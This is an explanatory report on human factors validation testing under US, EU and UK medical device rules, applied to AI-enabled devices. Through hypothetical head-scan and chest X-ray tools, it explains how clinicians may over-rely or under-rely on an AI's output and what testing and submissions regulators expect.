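# Human factors validation testing as a regulatory requirement for AI interfaces

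## What human factors validation tests, and why it is proposed for AI

Makers of medical devices carry out human factors validation testing at the end of development to find out whether a design leads people into dangerous mistakes. They recruit people who resemble the eventual users, give them the finished product, and watch them do every task on which someone's safety depends. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its main guidance on these tests in 2016. In a January 2025 draft, it proposed how makers should apply the same thinking to devices that show users the output of an AI model.

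The method is easiest to see on a device with no AI in it. An infusion set is the tubing that carries fluid from a pump into a patient's vein. Before purging the line (running fluid through it to drive out the air), the user has to disconnect it from the patient. Otherwise the purge can push air or an unmeasured dose of a drug into the bloodstream. In a hypothetical case from the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), three participants in a validation test started the purge before disconnecting the line. The observers saw the error but not its cause. In interviews afterwards, they learned that the appearance of the purge options on the screen had confused the participants. Two others, who had not made the error, raised the same problem, and all five suggested improvements. The maker redesigned the display and tested it again. Nobody made the error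 or reported confusion, and no new problem appeared.

Observers caught a mistake that the participants might never have reported, since people often do not notice their own errors. Instead of concluding that three participants had been careless, interviewers found the cause and learned that the screen had troubled five people rather than three.

### The terms

The *user interface* is everything through which the user and device interact, including displays, buttons, alarms, labels, instructions and training, so a confusing page in the manual is an interface defect just as a confusing screen is. A *use error* is a user's action, or failure to act, that produces a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. The FDA's 2016 definition also requires that device failure not be the sole cause and that harm be at least possible.

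A *critical task* is a user task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not done. Harm includes compromised medical care. Manufacturers identify these tasks by how severe the consequences could be, and give little weight to likelihood. The FDA reasons that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device.

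User testing takes place at two stages. *Formative evaluation* happens during design, to find problems while they are still cheap to fix. Makers can use rough mock-ups, ask participants to think aloud, and even recruit their own staff. The *human factors validation test* comes at the end, with the final interface, representative users, all the critical tasks and realistic conditions. (IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, has a counterpart called summative evaluation.) The FDA points out that if a maker skips the formative work and then finds design flaws in the validation test, that test was really a formative evaluation. Something similar happened with the infusion set, where the first round of testing exposed the flaw and the retest served as the validation.

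The test is mainly qualitative. The FDA asks makers to trace each serious error to its cause, even if only one participant made it, and to show that no reasonable change to the interface would prevent the error. It does not ask them to estimate how often an error occurs or to meet a numerical pass mark.

### Why information ranks last among risk controls

A *risk control* is a measure that removes or reduces a hazard. The FDA takes its order of preference from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices:

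1. Safe design, such as a connector that cannot fit the wrong port, or the removal of a feature that people select by mistake.
2. Protective measures, such as guards, interlocks, low-battery alerts and warning screens that appear before the user can proceed.
3. Information for safety, meaning written warnings and training.

The FDA ranks information, such as manuals and training, last among ways to control risk because it works only if the user remembers it or looks it up. The manual may be out of reach when the problem arises, and people gradually forget what they learned in training. A connector shaped so that it can't fit the wrong port prevents the mistake even if the user has forgotten the instructions and has no manual.

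Even a well-written warning can fail, because people may read it, understand it and still ignore it. In another of the FDA's hypothetical tests, several users of a blood glucose meter pricked a finger without first wiping it with disinfectant. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but explained, "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept this *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all risk controls are in place, because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger.

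Where neither a design change nor a protective measure can remove a hazard, the FDA wants users to have at least enough information to understand and avoid it. If a test exposes errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes better instructions or extra training, it must supply test data showing that these changes reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### When the device offers a judgement

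The FDA breaks the use of a blood glucose meter into seven tasks: the user inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. An ordinary meter only provides the number. An AI-enabled device can also do much of the interpretation and sometimes suggest a decision. The physical steps may shrink to opening a file, so nearly all the remaining opportunities for error are in how the user understands the output.

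Suppose software in an emergency department examines head scans and reports whether they show signs of bleeding. A doctor can use the software correctly, read the result without difficulty, and still send home a patient with a bleed because the software missed it. A doctor can also dismiss the software's warning when the bleed is real. Both mistakes are errors of *reliance*, the user's choice to follow the AI's output or not, rather than errors in using the controls.

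| | The AI's output is right | The AI's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **User rejects or ignores it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Reducing one of these failures can increase the other. A designer can reduce over-reliance by making users suspicious of everything on the screen, but they will then reject more correct outputs as well. That design would still score well on a test that contained only wrong outputs, because such a test can't measure how often users reject correct ones.

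*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. In its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, the FDA warns that this bias can lead clinicians to rely too heavily on software recommendations, especially when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices also notes that many AI models are opaque and depend on correlations in data that may not match any plausible biological mechanism. A doctor who cannot tell why the software reached its answer has fewer ways to notice that the answer is wrong.

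The FDA's most preferred kind of risk control is safe design, and its examples include automating functions that people tend to get wrong by hand. This is sensible advice for a pump that counts drops. But when the automated function is a judgement that a person still has to accept or reject, automation removes one use error and creates the opportunity for another.

Whether believing a wrong output counts as a use error depends on what the maker expects of the user. Under the 2016 definition, the user must have done something the maker did not expect, and device failure must not be the only cause. If the maker expects doctors to check each result against the scan, a doctor who skips the check fits the definition fairly well. If the maker expects doctors to follow the result, the harm looks like a device failure, which testing the model's accuracy can catch. The case for user testing is therefore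 strongest where the maker relies on a person to catch the model's mistakes. The product's safety then depends partly on how well that person catches them, which the model's accuracy alone does not measure.

Extending the test in this way is a smaller step than it may seem, because the FDA's account of use-related hazards already covers designs that cause people to misinterpret information or fail to act on it. One of its examples from 2016 describes under-reliance without using the term. A user ignored a real warning that a device was overheating because the device had given repeated false alarms. The device then stopped working, and the patient's therapy was delayed or missed. The possible remedies start with reducing the false alarms, followed by a stronger warning in the manual and more training.

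The same example shows why reliance is harder to test than a purge screen. The user disbelieved the warning because that particular device had given false alarms before. A test participant using it for the first time would probably have heeded the warning. Over-reliance may likewise grow over months in which the software is nearly always right, and a single session cannot easily reproduce that. Redesigning a screen fixed the confusion over the purge options, but misplaced trust may not come from any one screen.

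### Supplying information or measuring results

Regulators who worry about reliance can impose either an *information mandate* or an *outcome test*. A maker meets an information mandate by supplying information, whether or not it changes what users do. An outcome test measures what users do or understand, and the maker's compliance depends on the result. Human factors validation is an outcome test, although it produces a reasoned analysis of errors rather than a score.

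American law on decision-support software contains something close to an information mandate. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts that Congress exempted some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one of the four criteria for exemption is that the maker intends the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Because this criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, a product could meet it even if few clinicians ever carried out the review.

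The head-scan software could satisfy a disclosure rule and still fail an outcome test. If a rule requires the maker to disclose the model's accuracy, the data behind it and its known weaknesses, the maker could put all of this on a page one click away from the result, including a plain statement that the model often misses bleeding in patients who have recently had brain surgery. A reviewer checking the page against the rule would find nothing missing. In an outcome test, a group of emergency doctors would use the same interface on a case in which a patient who recently had brain surgery has a bleed and the software reports none. If several doctors accept the result, and interviews show that they never opened the page, the interface fails the test.

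Conversely, an interface that discloses almost nothing, but makes doctors record their own reading before it shows the software's, would fail the disclosure rule. It might still do well when tested with doctors.

Information mandates have advantages. A reviewer can check compliance by reading, the maker doesn't have to recruit participants, and a hospital's purchasing committee may make good use of information that a doctor on a night shift never reads. Outcome tests cost more, and their results depend on which users and cases the maker chooses. They can also make a product look better than it is, because participants may be, in the FDA's words about early-stage testing, "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful," so a failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. Still, outcome tests measure what the regulator cares about, and the ranking of risk controls gives some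 reason to doubt that information alone will change it.

In its 2025 draft on AI, the FDA describes transparency as making sure that important information is both accessible and "functionally comprehensible," and connects it to the device's usability as well as to information sharing. A reviewer can confirm from documents that information is accessible, but finding out whether people understand it well enough to act on it requires testing with people.

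### From device accidents to AI

The field began in response to accidents. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Its software was at fault, but operators had also grown used to pressing a key to continue past cryptic error messages. By 1996 the FDA held manufacturers responsible for such behaviour. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, a presentation for industry by Hoste, Feng and Wiyor, quotes the preamble to that year's Quality System Regulation, in which the agency classed user error as a nonconformity because manufacturers should have considered human factors during design. The FDA issued its first guidance on use safety in 2000. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition of its usability standard, IEC 62366, in 2007 and replaced it with IEC 62366-1 in 2015. The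 FDA issued a new draft guidance in June 2011, which drew more than 600 public comments. According to Citeline's *FDA To Clarify Scope Of Devices Covered By Human Factors Guidance*, agency staff promised to be more specific about which devices the guidance covered. The FDA published the final version in February 2016.

The 2016 guidance came with a draft list of the 16 device types for which the FDA most wanted human factors data. According to Hoste and colleagues, the list includes infusion pumps, ventilators and surgical robots, but no software that interprets images or recommends a diagnosis. The 2025 draft guidance covers that kind of software. Henry and Forton (2026) note in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions* that the draft's title doesn't mention human factors, but that the draft contains fairly detailed recommendations on use-related risk, interface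 design and validation testing. The FDA revised the 2016 guidance for the first time on August 3, 2026. Two consultancies, Research Collective in *Revised Human Factors Guidance* and Emergo by UL in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), agree that the revision brings the definitions closer to the international standards and leaves the core expectations for testing unchanged.

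## Finding out whether a test is required and what must be submitted

In the United States, any legal duty to run a human factors validation test comes from a quality-system regulation that covers most devices or from special controls that the FDA attaches to some device types, not from FDA guidance. In its 2022 draft guidance on human factors submissions, the FDA explains that "should" marks a suggestion or recommendation, and that a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the law. A maker needs to check the regulation and any special controls before turning to the guidance, which mostly concerns what to send the agency.

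### The quality-system regulation

The Quality Management System Regulation, which governs how manufacturers design, produce and document their devices, took effect on February 2, 2026. It makes the international standard ISO 13485:2016 part of US law, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).

*Requirements for a quality management system*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires makers of class II and class III devices, the FDA's moderate- and high-risk classes, to follow the standard's clause on design and development. The clause also applies to devices automated with software in class I, the lowest-risk class, though most class I devices are exempt. It therefore almost always covers an AI product that counts as a device. If the maker doesn't comply, the device is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against the product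 and the people responsible.

Under the design clause, makers must write down the requirements the product has to meet, including usability requirements suited to its intended use. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, points out that the standard does not define usability requirements, although it requires makers to be able to verify or validate each one on the product.

Much therefore depends on what the maker writes. If the company behind the head-scan software writes that an emergency doctor must be able to notice when the software's result conflicts with the scan, it needs some evidence that doctors can do this, and a test with users is the obvious way to get it. If the company writes only that the result must be legible, it commits itself to much less.

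The FDA has no list of devices that need a test. In the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall for industry, Andrea Fiala of the agency's human factors team says that the FDA neither exempts any device from human factors work by definition nor requires it of any, and that makers should use their own procedures to decide when to run a validation test.

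Inspectors can review that decision. They may examine a maker's quality-system records, including those from before February 2026, according to the FDA's 2026 answers to common questions about the regulation. A maker that never tested would need other evidence that the product meets its usability requirements.

### Special controls for particular device types

The FDA already requires makers of some device types to test. When it places a device type in class II, it can attach special controls, which are conditions that every product of that type must meet. These controls take precedence over the FDA's 2026 guidance on submissions. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes the agency as writing that makers "should" follow recommendations for their device type and "must" follow requirements.

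One such type is consumer software that takes an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), as the Apple Watch does. The FDA put it in class II in *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022). The special controls, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2345*, require testing to demonstrate that people can use the device correctly after reading only its labelling, and that they can "correctly interpret the device output and understand when to seek medical care." AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the same two conditions for consumer software that analyses the signal from an optical pulse sensor.

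This is a legally binding test of outcomes, and it covers more than whether users can read the screen. A person with chest pain might see that the app found no irregular rhythm and conclude that the pain can wait. That person has read the screen correctly but has not understood when to seek care. However, the condition concerns what users understand, and people can understand a warning without following it, as did those who skipped the disinfectant before pricking a finger.

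21 CFR 886.1100, the regulation for AI that screens photographs of the retina, explicitly requires human factors validation testing, but for a narrow purpose. *Diagnostic Devices* in the eCFR requires the maker to provide a training programme on how to take and process good images, and a validation test that "evaluates the effect of the training program on user performance." The maker must also have clinical data on how much the output varies with the user and the camera.

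The same regulation requires the maker to test whether users can take an adequate photograph, but for interpreting the result it requires only warnings in the labelling. These include a statement that the device gives only a screening diagnosis and that the patient must be told to get follow-up care. This difference is partly reasonable, because a bad photograph can spoil the output and the software does much of the interpreting. But a nurse could still take a negative result as proof that a patient's eyes are healthy, and the regulation doesn't require the maker to test whether the warnings prevent that.

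The eCFR sets a different kind of condition for software that characterises lesions suspicious for cancer. The special controls call for performance testing of whether the device "will improve reader performance as intended." Manufacturers can test this with a *reader study*, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the AI. Over-reliance lowers scores on the cases the software gets wrong, but it may go unnoticed if readers gain more from the software's correct outputs than they lose from its mistakes.

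None of these regulations requires a maker to show separately that users reject wrong outputs. A maker who fully complies may therefore know little about how users rely on the system's outputs.

The maker of a product can find its special controls by looking up the device type in the FDA's classification database and reading the regulation listed there. Each device type has a three-letter product code (QDA for the consumer ECG software). An entirely new type is not listed yet. The FDA writes its special controls when it authorises the first product, so the maker of that product should expect to negotiate them.

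### Working out what to submit

A maker seeks the FDA's permission to sell a device by filing a marketing submission. In the most common kind, the 510(k), the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. New types of devices with low or moderate risk go through a De Novo request, and high-risk devices go through premarket approval.

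*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) gives FDA guidance on how much human factors information to include in these submissions. The agency issued it on May 29 and began applying it on August 1. The guidance developed from a 2016 draft list of 16 priority device types, which the agency replaced in 2022 with a draft flowchart for devices in general. It does not cover products that combine a device with a drug.

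In their slides for the July town hall, Fiala and Maiorana (2026) set out the flowchart's four decision points:

- A. Is the product a modification of a device that the FDA has already authorised? The maker can also answer yes for a new product if the interface resembles that of one of its own marketed devices and it is reusing the evidence from that device. Yes leads to B, and no leads to C.
- B. Does the change affect the user interface, the users, the uses, the use environment, the training or the labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1. If so, the maker goes on to C.
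- C. Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add critical tasks or affect existing ones? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, the maker goes on to D.
- D. Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls, should the maker submit validation data? No means Category 2, and yes means Category 3.

The maker answers question C using its *use-related risk analysis*, a table that lists every user task, the possible errors in each, the harm they could cause and the measures taken against that harm. The category then determines what the maker must submit.

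| Content | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and high-level summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users, uses, use environments and training | | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the user interface | | Yes | Yes |
| Known use problems | | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for not submitting validation data | | Yes | |
| Summary of earlier analyses and formative evaluations | | | Yes |
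| Use-related risk analysis, with critical tasks | | Optional | Yes |
| Human factors validation test of the final design | | | Yes |

One of the FDA's worked examples is a new blood lancet, a small finger-pricking blade that a spring retracts after a single use. Because the device is new, the maker goes from A straight to C, where the risk analysis contains critical tasks. At D, though, the maker can point out that the interface is simple, that similar lancets have been sold for many years, and that the technology and labelling differ little from the predicate's. The submission therefore falls in Category 2 and includes no test data.

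The FDA works through two changes to an implanted infusion pump, which a doctor programs from a separate controller. In the first, the maker enlarges the drug reservoir. The labelling and software have to show the new volume, so the answer at point B is yes. The drug concentration, dose calculation and programming stay the same, so no critical task is affected and the submission falls into Category 2 at point C.

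In the second, the maker replaces the controller's monochrome screen with a small tablet that has a colour touchscreen and new menu icons. Doctors now carry out critical tasks on an unfamiliar and complex interface, and the device has a history of known use errors. This is Category 3. The maker has to run a new validation test and submit a full report. (A lesion-detection update that changes only the algorithm is, by contrast, one of the FDA's examples of Category 1.)

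### How much room point D leaves

Point D is new. The 2022 draft put new devices with any critical task in Category 3. Lenz (2026) writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that the draft seemed to increase the number of submissions that would need human factors data, and that the FDA added point D in response.

She criticizes the added point as subjective. She asks whether every device with a complex interface will need test data, or whether a history of safe use with similarly complex interfaces could be enough. The FDA has not given a general answer. Anthony Maiorana, acting lead of its human factors team, said at the town hall that the three considerations have no fixed order of importance and that submitters should weigh them together with others, such as clinical impact and users' familiarity with the device. He also declined to define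 a complex interface, because complexity depends on who uses the device and where.

Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, is more positive. Her team at the consultancy Emergo by UL had already persuaded the FDA many times to accept a justification in place of new test data, and she sees point D as formal acceptance of that practice. For a modified device, the guidance, as quoted by Al-Faruque, still calls for "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective," but makers can refer to data from their earlier submissions without sending it again.

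Lenz advises companies to have their results ready anyway, because in her experience FDA reviewers expect to see them and will probably ask. Since August 1, the electronic submission form has prompted every maker to identify a category and support the choice, according to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy. Lenz thinks more devices may need a validation study as a result. It is too early to know whether she is right, and the answer may differ by product. A company with years of complaint data on a familiar pump has a much stronger case for Category 2 than a company with a new kind of software.

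For AI products, much depends on how point D is read. The guidance, as Lenz quotes it, describes complex interfaces as ones that involve "programming, monitoring, and/or maintenance" or have many steps, such as connections and selections. The head-scan software has none of these. It displays one line of text, so by the guidance's description its interface looks about as simple as a lancet's. Its maker could try to argue for Category 2 by citing similar scan-reading products already on the market.

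Safe use of a similar product is weaker evidence for an AI product than for a lancet. People will probably handle two lancets with the same blade and spring in the same way, so safe use of one is good evidence about the other. Two AI products can have identical screens but make mistakes on different patients, at different rates, and in ways that are easier or harder for a doctor to spot. A record of safe use with one is therefore little evidence that doctors will catch the other's mistakes.

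The guidance gives reviewers several grounds for asking for a test in such a case. *Decision Point D and Other Changes That Will Affect Your Next FDA*, from humanfactors.ca, lists circumstances that weigh toward testing, including novel technological features, changes in the indications for use, more severe possible harm, and new recalls or complaints that trace back to use error. Maiorana named AI and adaptive algorithms among the features that keep changing what "complex" means. Whether the risk controls are adequate probably matters most. If the maker relies on a doctor also looking at the scan to guard against a missed bleed, the doctor's check is a risk control, and the maker needs evidence that it works.

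A maker who is unsure can ask the FDA through its Pre-Submission programme before submitting. This seems worth the delay for an AI product with critical tasks, since a request for test data in the middle of a review would cause a longer delay.

### Evidence that stays in the maker's files

The category determines what a maker sends to the FDA but doesn't affect how the maker should develop or test the device. Fiala said at the town hall that a Category 1 device is subject to the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in Category 3. The agency recommends that makers keep their human factors records whether or not they submit them, and Lenz thinks a footnote to this effect could lead to closer scrutiny during inspections.

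The lancet company may therefore have to show an inspector how it met its usability requirements, even though it sent the FDA no test data. The same goes for makers of class I software that needs no marketing submission. They never use the flowchart, but the quality-system regulation still applies to them.

A complete submission does not establish that a manufacturer has met the quality-system requirements for design validation. When asked whether following the guidance would satisfy the design validation clause of ISO 13485, Maiorana replied that compliance with the quality-system regulation was outside the guidance's scope.

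### What changed in August 2026

In August, the FDA revised its 2016 guidance on how to carry out human factors work to align it with the new May guidance on what to submit. According to Research Collective, the FDA updated the definitions, shortened the documentation section, which now refers makers to the May guidance, and deleted Appendix A, the human factors report outline that companies had used since 2016.

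The outline now appears in the May guidance with two sections swapped, so the risk analysis and the list of critical tasks are next to each other. Companies whose templates cite Appendix A need to update them. FDA still describes the revised document's contents as recommendations.

Most of the new definitions make little practical difference, but the one for *abnormal use* could matter for AI. Abnormal use is conduct that a maker is not expected to design against. The 2016 version covered reckless or rule-breaking behaviour and sabotage. According to Research Collective, the revised version applies only when the user knowingly and deliberately departs from normal use and the maker has no reasonable way left to control the risk through the interface.

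A doctor who knows that the instructions say to check every scan might decide, on a busy night, to accept the software's result without looking at the scan. Although this omission is deliberate, the maker cannot dismiss it as abnormal use if a reasonable change to the interface, such as asking for the doctor's own reading first, would have reduced the risk. If the doctor instead drifts into skipping the check without ever deciding to, the omission does not meet the definition of abnormal use.

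### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which binds makers directly, sets out usability duties in Annex I, which contains the general safety and performance requirements for all devices. Under section 5, makers must reduce as far as possible the risks that arise from a device's ergonomic features and the environment of use. They must also take account of users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training and, where relevant, their medical and physical conditions. Section 4 ranks risk controls in the same order as the FDA does.

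Section 22 of Annex I adds duties for devices that lay people use. The maker must reduce as far as possible the risk of error in handling the device and, if applicable, in interpreting the results. The American special control for consumer ECG software addresses the same danger but requires the maker to demonstrate correct interpretation by testing, whereas Annex I specifies no test and lets the maker choose its evidence.

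Most makers use IEC 62366-1, a voluntary standard that includes a summative evaluation with users. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission had not done this for IEC 62366-1 by the end of 2024, so makers should check the current list before relying on the presumption.

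Makers will find it hard to avoid the usability engineering standard IEC 62366-1. They must design in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art, and for devices outside the lowest-risk class, a *notified body* normally examines their documentation. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. MedDeviceGuide, an industry guide, reports that notified bodies expect a usability engineering file under IEC 62366-1. A maker could use another method, but would have to convince the notified body that it was as good.

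The standard is voluntary in the United States too. The FDA recognises it, and a maker can declare conformity with it in a submission, but the declaration does not replace the human factors evidence the agency asks for. A company selling in both markets can usually plan a single test, if the test covers every critical task as the FDA defines the term.

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from the directive that the EU regulation replaced. ISO TC121 SC3 JWG1's *Deltas MDR MDD* (2016), a standards working group's comparison of the two EU texts, gives the directive's basic requirement that a device must not compromise the safety of patients or users when used as intended. The directive also requires makers to reduce the risk of use error from the device's ergonomic features and the environment. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, publishes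 its own human factors guidance, which is advisory. Northern Ireland applies the EU regulation.

### AI products outside device law

These duties apply only if the product is a medical device. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) notes that the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the US definition. The excluded kinds include administrative software, apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and decision-support software whose basis a health professional can independently review.

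The head-scan software does not qualify for the decision-support exemption, which excludes anything that analyses a medical image. A program that reads a patient's written record and suggests treatments to a doctor, with its reasons, may well qualify. The law exempts such a program because the doctor can check its recommendations, yet this is also when the case for testing how well the doctor checks them is strongest. Neither the quality-system regulation nor the submission guidance applies to an exempt program.

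General-purpose chatbots are outside the rules for a different reason. In both the US and the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant has not put a medical device on the market, even if a doctor asks it what might be wrong with a patient and relies on the answer as heavily as on the output of an authorised product. Promoting the same chatbot for diagnosis could bring it under device law.

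Hospitals increasingly have the means to build models for their own wards. The FDA says its quality-system regulation applies to manufacturers that intend to distribute devices commercially, so a hospital that uses its model only in-house seems to fall outside it. The EU is stricter. It exempts hospitals from most of the Medical Device Regulation for devices they make and use in-house, subject to conditions, but the relevant requirements of Annex I still apply, including those on use error.

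## Identifying how users could rely on the AI wrongly

Makers list the tasks for a validation test in the use-related risk analysis, usually long before they recruit participants, and any task missing from that list will probably be missing from the test. With AI products, it is easy to list what users click and read but leave out their judgement about whether the output is right.

### A tool that flags collapsed lungs

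Suppose a company makes software that emergency departments use to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A lung collapses when air gets into the space between it and the chest wall. Small collapses often heal without treatment, but a large one can press on the heart and kill the patient, and a ventilator can quickly enlarge a small one. Doctors treat a serious collapse by pushing a tube between the ribs to let the air out, which can injure a patient who did not need it.

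When an emergency physician opens a film, the software displays either "Collapsed lung suspected", with an outline around the area and a confidence score from 0 to 100, or "No collapsed lung detected". The physician often has to act before a radiologist has seen the film. According to the instructions, the software is only for adults who stood or sat upright for the X-ray, and the physician must examine every film and treat the software's result as a second opinion.

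The software is wrong on 5% of films. Assume that its errors fall like this in every 1,000 films:

| | Lung collapsed | Lung not collapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the film | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software's flags are much less reliable than its negative results, which the overall error rate doesn't show. Of the 80 flagged films, 40 show no collapse, so a flag is wrong half the time. Of the 920 films without a flag, the software missed a collapse in only 10, or about 1%. Physicians who work with the software for a few months may notice this difference. They might then stop checking the negative results and start ignoring the flags, and both habits would put patients with a collapsed lung at risk.

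### The steps of IEC 62366-1

The international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, gives makers an order for finding such problems. The table of contents of IEC's *Medical devices* (2015) lists nine steps, from describing the users to testing the finished interface. A companion report, IEC's *Medical devices* (2016), gives advice on carrying them out.

| Step | What it produces | In the X-ray example |
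|---|---|---|
| 1. Use specification | A description of the medical purpose, the patients, the users, the place of use and how the device works | Emergency physicians, including trainees on night shifts; adults X-rayed upright |
| 2. Interface characteristics related to safety | A list of the features that matter for safety and the use errors each could lead to | An outline on one lung could draw attention away from the other |
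| 3. Hazards and hazardous situations | A list of what could hurt someone and the circumstances that would expose them to it | A patient with an undetected collapse goes on a ventilator |
| 4. Hazard-related use scenarios | Descriptions of how users' tasks and errors could lead to those situations, and how severe the harm would be | A hurried physician agrees with a wrong "no" and sends the patient to surgery |
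| 5. Choice of scenarios for summative evaluation | The scenarios to test, with the reasons for choosing them | Every scenario that could end in death or serious injury |
| 6. Interface specification | Testable requirements for the interface, including its risk controls, and a decision on whether users need instructions or training | The result stays hidden until the physician has recorded a reading |
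| 7. Evaluation plan | What the maker will test, when, how, with which users and after what training | Three rounds with mock-ups, then a final test with emergency physicians |
| 8. Design and formative evaluation | A working interface and a record of the problems found and fixed | Physicians take a missing outline to mean that the film is clear, so the maker changes the wording |
| 9. Summative evaluation | Evidence on whether people can use the final interface safely, with a cause for each serious error | Two physicians accept a missed collapse, and interviews reveal why |

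Steps 2 to 4 supply most of the use-related risk analysis. For an AI product, the people who write this analysis need to know how the model fails as well as how users do. FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, warns that a model can learn an irrelevant feature of its training data, such as the rulers that appear in clinical photographs of melanomas. In the same way, an X-ray model could learn to recognise chest tubes if most patients with collapsed lungs in its training data had already received treatment. It would then do worst on untreated patients, the ones an emergency physician needs help with. The human factors team has to ask the maker's data scientists, who may well know about this weakness.

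At step 5, the maker can test every hazard-related scenario or choose scenarios by how severe the harm could be. The maker therefore can't leave out the missed collapse just because it occurs on only 10 films in 1,000.

The maker may have to repeat some steps. If the final test exposes an error that a better design could prevent, the maker returns to the interface specification, or goes back further if the test exposes an unforeseen hazard. The process exchanges information with risk management throughout, and a chart by Engler, Reisemann and colleagues (2024) for the German UPA, a professional association for usability, marks these inputs and outputs. They need particular care with AI because engineers usually record the model's errors in one file and the human factors team records users' errors in another, but a physician's acceptance of a wrong result belongs in both.

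*Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a position paper by specialists from the Johner Institute, Siemens, Philips and other companies, gives recommendations for applying each step of the standard to AI. Official guidance is still in preparation. *Medical devices*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists August 3, 2026 as the start date for work on a committee draft of IEC TS 62366-3, which will cover AI and machine learning. The abstract on that page says the document will provide tutorial information and guidance, so it is unlikely to add requirements for manufacturers.

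### What the FDA asks for in its draft on AI

The January 2025 draft covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, and much of it concerns data and models. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was still a draft on October 1, 2026, when the FDA made finishing it one of its top priorities for the coming fiscal year. The year before, the FDA had it on the lower-priority B-list. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers may ask, but its recommendations could change.

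The FDA counts anyone who will interpret the output as a user, even someone who never touches the device. A surgeon who sees only the words "No collapsed lung detected" in a patient's record would be a user of the X-ray tool, and might not have the film at hand. The agency also wants the risk assessment to consider "user tasks and knowledge tasks" from installation onwards. It does not define a knowledge task, but the term seems from context to mean something users must know or understand to act safely. For the X-ray tool, an example would be knowing that the software is not meant for patients lying down.

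In Appendix D, on usability evaluation, the FDA treats interpreting and using the output as a task that people can get wrong, like any physical step. Its reasoning is that users may be unable to check a recommendation for themselves, even with complete information about the model. The agency expects more difficulty when:

- users have little training in interpreting model outputs
- the situation calls for urgent action
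- the model has no evident biological mechanism behind it
- the model changes through updates

The X-ray tool certainly meets the second condition and probably the first. But a physician can often check its result by looking for the collapsed lung on the film. The output of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to check because there is no image to look at. Emergo by UL reads the draft as asking the maker of such a tool to assess whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert.

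Makers who choose to submit a usability evaluation under Appendix D should show that users can find the relevant information and apply it. For complex devices, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. Recording what users did is important because a physician can explain a result correctly and still act on it wrongly.

Appendix D formally covers evaluations that support risk controls when the maker does not have to submit a validation report. If a product has critical tasks, as the X-ray tool does, the maker follows the general human factors guidance and runs a full validation test. The appendix is still useful for deciding what to look for. The general guidance focuses on serious harm, but the appendix says that makers may need to address any risk from misinterpretation. It does not tell makers to include wrong outputs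 in the evaluation, though without them makers probably could not learn whether users recognise an inappropriate recommendation.

Appendix B, on transparency, describes a design process that runs alongside this one. The maker studies the context of use, identifies the users' tasks and works out what could go wrong if information is missing or unclear. It then decides who needs which information and when, builds that information into the product, and checks with intended users that they receive and understand it. For the X-ray tool, a warning about patients lying down is far more useful next to the film than in documents sent to the hospital's purchasing department.

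The FDA adds that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, and that poorly designed explanations or visualisations can significantly mislead users. The outline on the X-ray is a visualisation, so the company needs to test it as part of the interface.

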